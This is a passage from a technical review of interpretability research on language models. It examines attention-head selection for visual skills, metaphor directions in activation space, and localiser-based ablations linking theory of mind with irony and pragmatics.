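R(h,k) > z and R(h,k) ≥ λ · max R(h,j) over all other skills j.

The fixed minimum z is 0.3 for two of their models and 0.1 for the third. With λ = 2, the head that scored 4 for counting and 3.8 for size fails, because it would need at least 7.6 for counting. The head that scored 1.2 and 0.1 passes. A higher λ gives a smaller, more specialised set of heads. For each skill, Li and Li try values from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and keep the one that gives the most separable set. They score heads separately at the last token, where the model produces its answer, and at all earlier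 tokens, where it processes the picture and question.

### Separability as a number

Li and Li measure the effect of a whole set of heads by patching and by erasure. Patching replaces the heads' outputs with those from the edited picture, and its effect is the share of answers that switch to the edited picture's answer. Erasure multiplies the outputs by 0, −0.25 or −0.5, and its effect is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, averaged over the three settings. The negative multipliers reverse the outputs, which goes beyond ordinary ablation.

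From each effect they subtract the average effect of ten sets of random heads, matched as closely as possible to the selected ones. If Adj(H,j) is this adjusted effect of a set H on skill j, the separability of the set H_k chosen for skill k is

Sep(H_k) = Adj(H_k, k) − max Adj(H_k, j) over all other skills j.

Here is an invented example for a set of counting heads.

| Share of answers that switch | Counting | Position | Size | Distance |
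|---|---|---|---|---|
| After patching the counting heads | 62% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| After patching random heads | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Adjusted effect, in points | 58 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Separability is 58 − 9 = 49 points. If patching the same heads had switched 70% of the size answers, the adjusted effect on size would be 65 points and separability would be −7. A negative score means the heads matter more to some other skill than to the one they were chosen for. Because the formula subtracts the largest other effect, not the average, a large effect on a single other skill is enough to make the score low.

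Li and Li compared DISCO with three earlier approaches on three small open-weight models. The rule taken from V-SEAM keeps the top-scoring heads, here 20 per skill. The rule taken from NOTICE keeps heads more than two standard deviations above the average and discards any that qualify for several skills. The third approach, from *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025), selects the whole layer with the largest effect. The table gives separability in points, averaged over the four skills and both interventions.

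| Model | Vision Function Layer | V-SEAM | NOTICE | DISCO | DISCO's lead over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.34 | −3.74 | 3.60 | 28.40 | 24.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.02 | 6.39 | 14.20 | 32.58 | 18.38 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.91 | −4.17 | 6.28 | 20.03 | 13.75 |

DISCO has an advantage because it chooses λ to maximise separability, which is also the measure used to compare the methods, though Li and Li calculated the final scores on questions they had not used to select heads. They also tried other selection rules on the same head scores in Qwen2.5-VL. Taking the top 20 heads gave a separability of −4.69, and discarding heads that appeared on several lists raised it to 8.40. Using a single λ for all skills gave 23.54, and using a separate λ for each skill gave 28.40. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing each head's effects across skills rather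 than from tuning λ for each skill.

Counting was the most separable skill in two of the models, scoring 42.0 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 54.0 in Qwen3-VL. Position was much less separable in Qwen3-VL and Gemma, scoring 8.8 and 9.7 points. In both, patching the position heads (replacing their outputs) gave a separability above 20, but erasing them gave about −4. Patching thus changed answers about position fairly selectively, while erasing the heads harmed some other skill more than position.

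The answer format also made a large difference, as the separability scores for Qwen2.5-VL show.

| Heads found using | Tested on answers in words | Tested on labels | Tested on true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in words | 40.06 | 6.67 | 8.10 |
| Labels | 11.10 | 18.49 | 8.55 |
| Both | 32.53 | 14.91 | 10.78 |

Heads found with one format were much less separable when tested on the other, which confirms that a search can confuse format with skill. Using both formats helps but may not remove all the confusion. When models answer in words, counting answers contain numbers and position answers contain words such as "left", so heads that help produce numbers can still be mistaken for counting heads. With labels or true-or-false answers, all four skills share the same possible outputs, and separability is much lower. Part of that drop could have another cause, such as patching switching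 answers less effectively in those formats. Picture style made little difference, with scores between 23.3 and 29.4 for every combination tested.

How much the effects of random head sets vary depends on the intervention. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) selected 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by varying and recombining the search settings of two earlier papers. They forced each set to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the answer followed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the selected sets clearly beat its random counterparts. When they instead blocked the heads from attending to the image, random sets had almost no effect and two of the selected sets clearly stood out. Li and Li's average over ten random sets is more reliable than a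 single draw, but subtracting it does not show how many random sets would have done as well as the chosen one.

### Two sets of heads on one task

Counting the apples to the left of a box requires both counting and position. Li and Li call two sets of heads composable if erasing both does more harm to such a task than erasing either one. Erasing more heads tends to do more harm anyway, so they add random heads to each single set to make the numbers equal. If E is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, H_A and H_B are the heads for the two skills, and R_A and R_B are random sets matched to them, then

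Comp(A+B) = E(H_A and H_B) − max{E(H_A and R_B), E(H_B and R_A)}.

Suppose erasing the counting and position heads together spoils 40% of the answers, erasing the counting heads with random heads spoils 30%, and erasing the position heads with random heads spoils 26%. Composability is then 40 − 30 = 10 points.

Li and Li also extended separability to tasks that need two skills. They took the adjusted effect of erasing the heads for the two required skills and subtracted the adjusted effect of erasing the heads for the other two. They scored DISCO on this measure.

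| Task | Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | Composability | 12.82 | 13.65 | 2.42 |
| | Separability | 28.97 | 32.70 | 14.81 |
| Counting and position | Composability | 8.28 | 2.30 | −1.53 |
| | Separability | 29.26 | 35.10 | 5.37 |
| Distance and size | Composability | −2.12 | 8.47 | 8.92 |
| | Separability | −7.62 | −2.52 | −0.31 |

DISCO had the highest average composability of the four methods in every model, although in Gemma it led by less than a point. Its average separability on these tasks was the highest in both Qwen models and the lowest in Gemma.

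On the distance and size task, separability was negative in all three models, so erasing the heads for counting and position did at least as much harm as erasing the heads for distance and size. The design of the questions may explain this. Zhang and colleagues wrote the simple size questions about objects at roughly equal distances from the camera, so a model can answer by comparing how much of the picture each object fills. In the combined task, the objects are at different distances, and a small nearby object can fill more of the picture than a large distant one. Heads that compare apparent size would help little there and might even mislead the model. Combining the two skills may require a computation that neither skill needs alone.

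A positive composability score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it can arise without the heads working together. In the invented example, 70% of answers survive the first single intervention and 74% survive the second. If the two kinds of damage were independent, 0.70 × 0.74 ≈ 52% would survive both, leaving aside the small effect of the random heads. The loss would then be 48%, and composability would be 18 points.

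Geneticists face the same problem when they disable two genes at once. In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025) tested rules for predicting how fast yeast grows with two mutations that do not interact. One rule, the equivalent of Li and Li's comparison with the larger single drop, predicts that the double mutant grows as fast as the slower of the two single mutants. This rule consistently overestimated growth, whereas multiplying the two single mutants' growth rates was accurate on average. Two unrelated mutations therefore usually do more harm together than the worse one does alone. By the same reasoning, two unrelated sets of heads could easily have positive composability.

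Close cooperation could even lower the score. For example, the position heads might pick out the apples to the left of the box, and the counting heads might count only those. If erasing either set completely disrupts its step, the answer is already wrong, and erasing the other set can do no further harm. Composability would then be close to zero even though the model had combined the two skills. Similarly, in genetics, a second mutation that damages the same protein complex may not reduce growth any further. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* treats a double mutant that matches one of the single mutants as evidence that the two genes interact.

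A larger drop when both sets are removed together also doesn't rule out duplication, since backup heads can make up for the loss of the main ones. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing a group of main and backup heads together had almost twice the summed effect of removing each head alone. Such redundancy may be common, since *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found several sets of heads in Llama 3 models that were each sufficient for a task. DISCO could miss this redundancy because it scores heads one at a time in an otherwise intact model, where a backup head may have little effect. Positive composability shows only that each set still matters when the other is removed.

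Patching could test more directly whether the model combines the skills. A researcher could replace the position heads' outputs with those from a picture in which the box has moved, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then reported the number of apples to the left of the box's new position, the counting heads would be using the position heads' outputs. Li and Li could use only erasure on the combined tasks, because those questions had no edited pictures to patch from.

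## Metaphor as a direction in activation space

A skill could correspond to a direction in activation space, to which many attention heads and neurons contribute, rather than to particular heads. Researchers have looked for such a direction for metaphor, but they disagree about whether a model has one direction for figurative language in general or a separate one for each kind of metaphor.

### Early probes

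*Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) trained probes to tell whether a marked word was metaphorical, as "won" is in "We won the argument". Half of the examples were metaphors. On LCC, a collection of web and news text, a probe reached 89.3% accuracy on activations from ELECTRA, a small model from 2020, and 74.9% on activations from a network with random weights. On TroFi, a collection covering 51 verbs, no trained model beat the random network by more than 1.3 points.

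The probes were then tested on data unlike their training data. On the English LCC test, with the same model and amount of training data, a probe trained on English LCC scored 82.3%, probes trained on Spanish, Persian or Russian LCC scored 77 to 78%, and probes trained on other English collections scored only 61 to 69%. Changing the language lowered scores less than changing the collection. The collections cover different parts of speech and follow different guidelines for what counts as a metaphor, so a metaphor probe partly learns the habits of the annotators who labeled its training data.

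### Swapping part of an activation

These probes could not show whether the models use the information. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) intervened on newer models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion weights. They used three datasets of short English sentences. One has 130 groups of sentences with metaphorical nouns, such as "The bear is a whale", and their paraphrases. Another contrasts adjectives in sentences such as "The wit is dry" and "The skin is dry". The largest has about 8,600 adjective phrases from eight domains, including temperature, taste and depth. Li and colleagues dropped a fourth dataset, on verbs, because the models did too poorly on it.

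The models performed three tasks. In identification, they saw four labelled examples and then labelled a new sentence "literal" or "metaphoric". In interpretation, they judged whether a paraphrase was apt, such as "The cake is delicious" for "The cake is heaven". In generation, they explained what an adjective meant in a given sentence. Identification accuracy ranged from 65% to 93%, except for Gemma 2 27B on the largest dataset. It scored 46% there, and Li and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of that dataset.

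To find where a model stores the distinction, they ran the model on "The wit is dry" and "The skin is dry" and patched activations from one run into the other, one position and layer at a time. Patching affected the label most at three places. Two were expected, namely the word that differed and the final colon, where the model produces its answer. The third was the full stop after the sentence, together with the token just before it. The full stop is the same in both sentences, so any difference in its activation must come from the words before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect at this third place was largest at layer 11.

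A full stop may collect much more than metaphor. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the activation at the full stop to represent the whole sentence. Li and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the relevant part of it with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a small subspace whose contents can be swapped between two inputs. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Then RRᵀh is the part of an activation h that lies in the subspace, and the swap is

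h_new = h_base − RRᵀh_base + RRᵀh_source.

The swap replaces the part of the base sentence's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the source sentence, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the subspace were just the first coordinate, swapping from (−3, 4, 0) into (2, 5, 1) would give (−3, 5, 1). Li and colleagues used a subspace that could point in any direction and had 16 or 32 dimensions out of several thousand. Training adjusted R over 1,000 steps so that each swap would raise the score of the new label and lower that of the old one, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

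The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that affect the network as a proposed simple algorithm predicts. Here the algorithm has one variable, either "literal" or "metaphoric", so the measure is the share of new examples on which the swap changes the label as expected. It ranged from 0.640 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.843 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Li and colleagues infer from the failures that some information about metaphor lies outside the subspace.

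Successful results also need careful interpretation, because training looks for any subspace that changes the label, and that subspace may not represent metaphor. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users of the method assume a well-fitting alignment is enough evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### One subspace or eight

If metaphor has a general representation, a subspace trained on all eight domains should work at least as well in each domain as one trained on that domain alone. The shared subspace did better in every domain in all seven models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the subspace trained only on depth changed 34% of labels in that domain, while the shared subspace changed 91%.

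The shared subspace was also trained on far more data. To check whether this explained its advantage, Li and colleagues retrained it on less data in one model, Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy.

| Domain tested | Subspace trained on that domain | Shared subspace, all data | Shared subspace, less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.441 | 0.581 | 0.513 |
| Depth | 0.227 | 0.924 | 0.855 |
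| Light | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.412 |
| Strength | 0.776 | 0.919 | 0.850 |
| Substance | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.524 |
| Taste | 0.587 | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| Temperature | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.447 |
| Texture | 0.506 | 0.767 | 0.587 |

With less data, the shared subspace still did better in six domains, though its lead for substance was within the margin of error. It did clearly worse for light and temperature. The amounts of data may also not be fully matched, because Li and colleagues seem to have taken 255 examples from each domain, the size of the smallest, which would still give the shared subspace about 2,000 in total.

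A larger problem is that the shared subspace was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. It had at least 16 dimensions, enough for a separate direction for each of the eight domains. Training on seven domains and testing on the eighth would show whether anything in the subspace generalizes to an unfamiliar kind of metaphor.

### From nouns to adjectives

Li and colleagues did test one kind of transfer, by steering with the difference between the average activations for metaphorical and literal sentences. They compared this vector with the direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. If D is the probability of "metaphoric" minus the probability of "literal", averaged over the literal sentences, the effect of steering them towards metaphor is

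(D after steering − D before) / (D for metaphorical sentences − D before).

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats the literal sentences as it normally treats metaphorical ones. On adjectives in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of averages had an effect of 0.471 and the logistic-regression direction only 0.051. The logistic-regression probe may have relied on features that the model hardly uses. In Gemma 2 27B, however, logistic regression had the larger effect, at 0.774 compared with 0.387 for the difference of averages.

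In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from adjectives had an effect of 0.254 on nouns. The vector from nouns had an effect of 0.666 on adjectives, which was larger than the effect of the adjectives' own vector. Part of that may be due to length, since a longer vector has a larger effect.

This transfer is better evidence for a general representation than the results within each dataset, because the datasets offer different shortcuts. Metaphorical adjectives tend to modify abstract nouns such as "wit" or "welcome", so a direction for abstractness could produce the right labels. In the noun dataset, the metaphor "The breeze is ice" ends in a noun and its literal counterpart "The breeze is cold" ends in an adjective, so a direction for parts of speech could work. Neither shortcut would obviously work on the other dataset.

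The effect on actual labels still varied greatly between models. Steering changed the labels of 5 of the 7 adjective sentences correctly classified as literal for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2 of 18 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### The icy pavement

Li and colleagues tested whether the same directions affect longer answers by steering every token of the models' explanations of adjectives. When asked what "icy" meant when applied to a pavement, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "extremely cold and slippery". After steering with either the difference of averages or the learned subspace, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly".

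Most explanations were harder to change. At the strength used for labels, both methods turned only 3% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones in Llama 3.1 70B. At five times that strength, they made 12% to 52% of literal explanations metaphorical across the models, and 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones literal. Another language model judged the explanations, and it agreed with one of the paper's authors on 79 of 100 outputs from Gemma 2 9B.

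The judge counted any abstract or emotional meaning as metaphorical. "Unfriendly" is an established sense of "icy", so steering may have made the model choose a different sense of the word without making it more likely to create metaphors. Li and colleagues suggest that the model might use another representation of metaphor, at a different position, when writing.

### Four adjectives and their own directions

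Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, reports that metaphor has no general direction in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. The study used four adjectives, "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy", in pairs of prompts such as these:

- The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was
- The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was

Tuomi took the activations at the final "was" in the two prompts and subtracted one from the other. To see which words the difference favoured, Tuomi multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for words. For "cold", the literal side favoured "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit", and the metaphorical side favoured "tense" and "mood". The metaphorical side favoured "sarcastic" for "sharp" and "gifted" for "bright".

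The directions from "cold" and "sharp" each brought their own subject matter into prompts about other metaphors. If these differences all contained one general literal-versus-figurative direction, adding the literal direction from "cold" to a prompt about a sharp review should have made the model return to literal sharpness. Instead, at three times its natural strength, it changed the continuation of "The tone was" from "very negative" to "below zero". Similarly, adding the direction from "sharp" to a prompt about a heavy mood made the model continue "The mood was" with "sharp".

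The angles between the directions fit this pattern. The cosine of the angle is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. "Cold" and "heavy", which both describe moods in these prompts, had a cosine of 0.58, while "bright" had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the other three. Tuomi proposes that a model represents a metaphorical use as the literal use plus a shift from one domain to another, such as from temperature to emotion. Tuomi limits the finding to these four words.

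### Whether the two results conflict

| | Li and colleagues | Tuomi |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, with 7 to 72 billion weights | One, with 2.7 billion |
| Metaphors | Three datasets of nouns and adjectives, the largest with about 8,600 phrases | Four adjectives, with four pairs of prompts each |
| Prompt | Labelled examples, then a request for a label | Two sentences of ordinary text, with no mention of metaphor |
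| Position | The full stop after the metaphor | "Was" in the next sentence, just before the predicted word |

The measurements are compatible because the two tasks require different information. To answer "literal" or "metaphoric", a model must reduce all kinds of metaphor to one distinction, and the full stop is a convenient place to store the result. Continuing "The atmosphere was" depends on what atmosphere is being described, and hardly on whether an earlier word was metaphorical.

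Tuomi's design also makes a general direction hard to detect. The prompts in each pair differ in topic and in the noun before "was", so the direction for "cold" includes the difference between talking about temperatures and talking about atmospheres. If the prompt called the reception "unfriendly" instead of "cold", it would contain no metaphor, but the model might well still predict "tense" after "The atmosphere was". Testing that prompt would show how much of the direction is due to the metaphor.

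The directions could still share a small figurative component. If each were the sum of a common part and an individual part, with the individual parts perpendicular to one another and to the common part, the low cosines for "bright" would mean that the common part is small. But even a small common part may be enough to change a label. Averaging over many adjectives would make the common part easier to find, because the individual parts would shrink in the average and the common part would not. Tuomi averages over several contrasts for other distinctions, but builds each metaphor direction from a single adjective. The method also misses any distinction that does not line up with the model's output vocabulary.

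The studies do disagree on interpretation. Li and colleagues conclude that they have found, at least in part, a general concept of metaphor, while Tuomi finds no single feature for figurative language. The steered explanations offer some support for a general concept. Under steering, "icy" was explained as unfriendly, "heated" as passionate and, in another example, "clear" as easy to understand. A direction tied to one domain should pull all three towards the same subject. But each adjective has only a few established senses, so a vague push from physical towards abstract meanings could produce the same result.

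Research on idioms suggests that a model could use shared components without a shared direction. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 245 idioms, mainly in a Llama model with about a billion weights. The researchers copied activations from early feed-forward blocks and selected attention heads while the model read an idiom such as "kick the bucket", then patched them into a run on a literal paraphrase such as "kick the container". This made continuations that fit the figurative meaning more likely and literal ones less likely, while patching random components had almost no effect.

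Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, also found heads in Gemma 2 2B that helped process many idioms. But the heads responded to a distinct direction for each idiom, and Gomes found no universal "idiom direction". If metaphor works the same way, removing the shared heads could impair the model's processing of many metaphors, even though a direction taken from one metaphor would not work for another.

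### What transfer between datasets shows

The transfer from nouns to adjectives might also occur without a shared direction. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for rhetorical questions, which make a point instead of asking for information. They trained separate probes on a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset, then tested each probe on both. Probes scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on the dataset they had not seen, where guessing scores 0.5.

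Even so, the probes had learned different directions, with cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues ranked the same questions with a probe from each dataset and compared the top fifths. Of the questions on either list, often less than 20% were on both, which for two lists of 100 means at most 33 in common. The Reddit direction gave high scores to questions that organise a long argument, while the Twitter direction gave them to short, abrupt ones such as "Wait, what?". One of the Reddit questions that the Twitter direction ranked highest was a sincere request for information.

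Some of this disagreement may come from how the probes estimate a direction. Even within one dataset, a difference-of-averages probe and a trained classifier shared only about 25% of their top-ranked questions by the same measure. The choice of dataset also matters, since the classifiers agreed almost perfectly when trained on the same data and much less when trained on different data.

Yao and colleagues warn against inferring a single shared direction from successful transfer. Successful steering doesn't justify that inference either. In Qwen3-32B, adding the direction from the Twitter data made generated questions more rhetorical, with average ratings of around 7 out of 10 at the highest strengths in several layers. This shows that the direction has an effect, but several other directions could have a similar one. Likewise, the noun and adjective vectors for metaphor could be different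 directions that both raise the score of "metaphoric".

### Labelling metaphors and using them

A direction that changes the label "metaphoric" may also have little to do with writing metaphors. People can recognise a metaphor they could not have invented, and a model can apply the label for reasons unrelated to what the metaphor means. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced metaphorical words with near-synonyms of the wrong part of speech, turning "The council appealed by case stated" into "The council complainant by case stated". GPT-4 then detected metaphors in 43.7% of the sentences, up from 34.7%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 46.4%, up from 28.7%. Every original sentence contained a metaphor, so a model that calls odd sentences metaphorical would score higher without understanding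 them better.

The subspace found by Li and colleagues could similarly represent oddness, abstractness or simply the answer to the current question. To test the last possibility, researchers could ask the same models to label the sentences as polite or rude, then swap the contents of the metaphor subspace. If the politeness labels changed too, the subspace would be storing answers in general. Li and colleagues measured how well their swaps changed metaphor labels, but not whether the swaps left other abilities intact, so their results do not establish separability.

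Their tasks also never required a model to write its own metaphor. A more direct test would remove the subspace while a model writes a story, then count the metaphors and check whether the rest of the writing is as good as before.

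## Irony, pragmatics and reasoning about other minds

A reader can often recognise a metaphor from the sentence alone, but irony usually depends on the situation and on what the speaker thinks of it. In one story from *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), Luca is stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding. When the GPS adds an hour to the journey, he says, "Great, we'll be early". In another, Oliver finds his manager's poems boring but tells the manager he loved them. Both speakers say something they don't believe, but Luca expects his companion to notice and Oliver hopes his manager won't. To tell irony from a lie, a reader has to work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

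Pragmatics is working out what someone means from their words and the context. Theory of mind is attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. If understanding irony requires theory of mind, a model may handle irony with the same general ability it uses for lies, hints and mistaken beliefs, rather than with a separate part. Tsvilodub and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence that people use some of the same brain regions for irony and theory of mind. A language model's design doesn't require this overlap, and a model might instead rely on a shortcut, such as treating cheerful words in an unhappy situation as ironic.

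### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use a functional localiser to find the brain regions that support an ability. They record brain activity while people read stories that require the ability and matched stories that don't, then find the regions that respond more to the first kind. For theory of mind, they usually compare false-belief stories with false-photograph stories. In a false-belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the reader has to say where Tom will look first. In a false-photograph story, a printed bus timetable goes out of date, and the reader has to say what it shows. Both stories involve an outdated version of the facts, but only the first requires the reader to think about somebody's mind.

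In a language model, researchers record the output of every layer while the model processes each story. A unit here is one coordinate of such an output vector. For each unit, they calculate

t = (mean on target stories − mean on control stories) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C),

where s² is the variance of the unit's activation within a group of stories and n is the number of stories in that group. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on target stories and 0.8 on control stories, with a variance of 0.2 in each group. With 10 stories of each kind, t is 2. With 100 of each kind, it is 6.3. The researchers then ablate the units with the highest values and retest the model.

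AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They identified units by comparing the models' activations on sentences with those on lists of non-words. Zeroing these units impaired the models on language tasks, and the units' activations predicted human brain activity better than those of random units.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing those activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Zeroing a set that contains such units would damage language whatever the rest of the set does. They also think that comparing activations tends to select these units because their activations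 are so large. This explanation is less convincing for a t-test, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged.

### Ten stories of each kind

*The LLM Language Network* also contained preliminary results on arithmetic and theory of mind. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up on these results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion weights. Their theory-of-mind localiser used 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories. Their arithmetic localiser contrasted 100 sums involving large numbers with 100 involving small numbers.

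They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values. For comparison, they separately zeroed the 1% with the lowest t-values and a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times for each model. They measured the damage on three collections of false-belief questions and three of mathematical or visual reasoning problems.

Zeroing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing the controls on any of the six tests. On the text-only mathematics test, zeroing the units with the lowest t-values did significantly more damage than zeroing the selected ones. On all three false-belief tests, zeroing the arithmetic units did more damage than zeroing the theory-of-mind units.

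However, the units with the lowest t-values are a poor control. A strongly negative t means that a unit responds much more to false photographs than to false beliefs, so it distinguishes the two kinds of story as well as a unit with a strongly positive t. A model can represent a false belief by lowering a coordinate as easily as by raising it. But the poor control doesn't explain why the selected units did no more damage than random ones.

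The small number of stories might explain this. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has about 131,000 units. Even if none of them responded to mental states, about 1,300 would pass a one-sided test at the 1% level by chance, which is as many as the method selects. The arithmetic localiser had ten times as many examples, so its selection was less noisy. The arithmetic localiser may also have found units that help with difficult problems in general. In people, harder sums engage the "multiple demand" network, which supports many kinds of effortful thinking, and a model might use similar general-purpose units to answer false-belief questions.

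### A larger set of stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues first looked for a link between theory of mind and pragmatics in models' test scores. They ran 22 theory-of-mind tests and 16 pragmatics tests, which included irony and sarcasm, on 48 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.68.

Larger models do better at both pragmatics and theory of mind, so the two scores could be correlated without any shared mechanism. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training and its score on one other ability. Theory-of-mind scores improved the prediction more than scores on grammar or on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). But pragmatics and theory of mind might both depend on general reasoning, which the grammar and entailment tests measure only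 in part.

They then built four sets of localiser stories from material used in brain-imaging studies. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories or questions for each of 14 conditions.

| Set | Target stories | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | False beliefs, and desires at odds with events | Outdated pictures or documents, descriptions of people and things, mechanical causes |
| Communicative intent | Ironic and deceitful remarks | Literal and meaningless remarks |
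| Game beliefs | What a player in a money game believes | How much money the player ends up with |
| Moral intent | Knowingly exposing someone to harm | Accidentally harming oneself |

Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed units in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They selected up to 1% of each model's units, all with significant positive or negative t-values, and compared them with an equal number of units whose t-values were closest to zero. They used eight versions of the localiser, including stricter ones that compare each kind of target story separately with each kind of control story.

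The table shows how far accuracy dropped for the pooled version of each set and on average over all eight versions. "Extra" is this drop minus the drop from zeroing the control units, so a negative value means zeroing the control units reduced accuracy more.

| Localiser | Theory of mind | Extra | Pragmatics | Extra | Grammar and entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent beliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
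| Game beliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Communicative intent | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average of all eight | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

These are regression coefficients, not percentage points. If they are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for such regressions, a fall of 0.25 would lower an accuracy of 70% by about 5.5 points, and a fall of 0.06 would lower it by 1.3.

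The average falls in theory of mind and pragmatics were both statistically reliable, as was the small extra fall in each. The fall of 0.13 in grammar and entailment was not reliable (95% interval −0.10 to 0.35). Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the two social abilities share units. But most of the damage also occurred when they zeroed the control units. The difference between the fall in pragmatics and the fall in grammar and entailment was 0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41, so the results don't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability.

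The small average advantage over the control units depends heavily on the game stories. For the other seven localisers, the average extra fall is only about 0.01 for each social ability. The game localiser was also the only one that reliably damaged grammar and entailment. Its target questions ask the model to choose between two explanations, such as a player cheating or a computer glitch, while its control questions ask for a sum of money. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer, so some of the selected units may help the model write an explanation or a number. Li and Li found a similar confusion between skill and answer format when studying counting.

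The latent-belief stories provide better evidence. But the pooled version compares them with several kinds of control story, and some of these, such as a plain description of a penguin, don't require the model to remember an outdated fact. The stricter version had an extra effect of 0.14 on theory of mind and 0.15 on pragmatics, compared with 0.27 and 0.22 in the pooled version, although the difference between the versions was within the margin of error.

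### The irony localiser

Zeroing the units picked out by the localiser built from ironic and deceitful remarks did no more damage to pragmatics than zeroing the control units, although this localiser should have been the most relevant. With the stricter version of the localiser, zeroing did reliably less damage than the control, with an extra effect of −0.13. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this failure puzzling.

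The question that follows each story may explain it. The model always has to say whether the remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. Its next word is then "ironic" or "deceitful" after a target story and "literal" or "meaningless" after a control story, so the localiser could find units that prepare these words instead of units that work out what the speaker meant. Many of the selected units were in the last layers, where a model would be expected to prepare its output.

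Tsvilodub and colleagues tested irony and sarcasm after the ablations, but their main results average these tests with others on metaphor, indirect speech and implied meaning. An ablation that impaired only the understanding of irony would barely change the average.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind stories | 10 target and 10 control | 100 for each condition |
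| Activation used | Average over the whole prompt | Last token before the answer |
| Selected units | Highest t-values | Largest t-values, positive or negative, if significant |
| Control units | Lowest t-values, or random | t-values closest to zero |
| Scoring | The model writes the letter of an answer | Probability of the words in each answer |

The number of stories matters more if the signal is weak, as it probably is for theory of mind. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place units with similar responses close together, then applied human localisers to it. They measured how much more the selected units responded to the target material, relative to the spread of responses. This difference was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and only 0.15 for theory of mind.

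Averaging over the whole prompt may weaken the signal further. False-belief stories mention people more often than false-photograph stories do, so the average may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning. The last token is closer to where the model uses the result of its reasoning, but answer formats also interfere most there.

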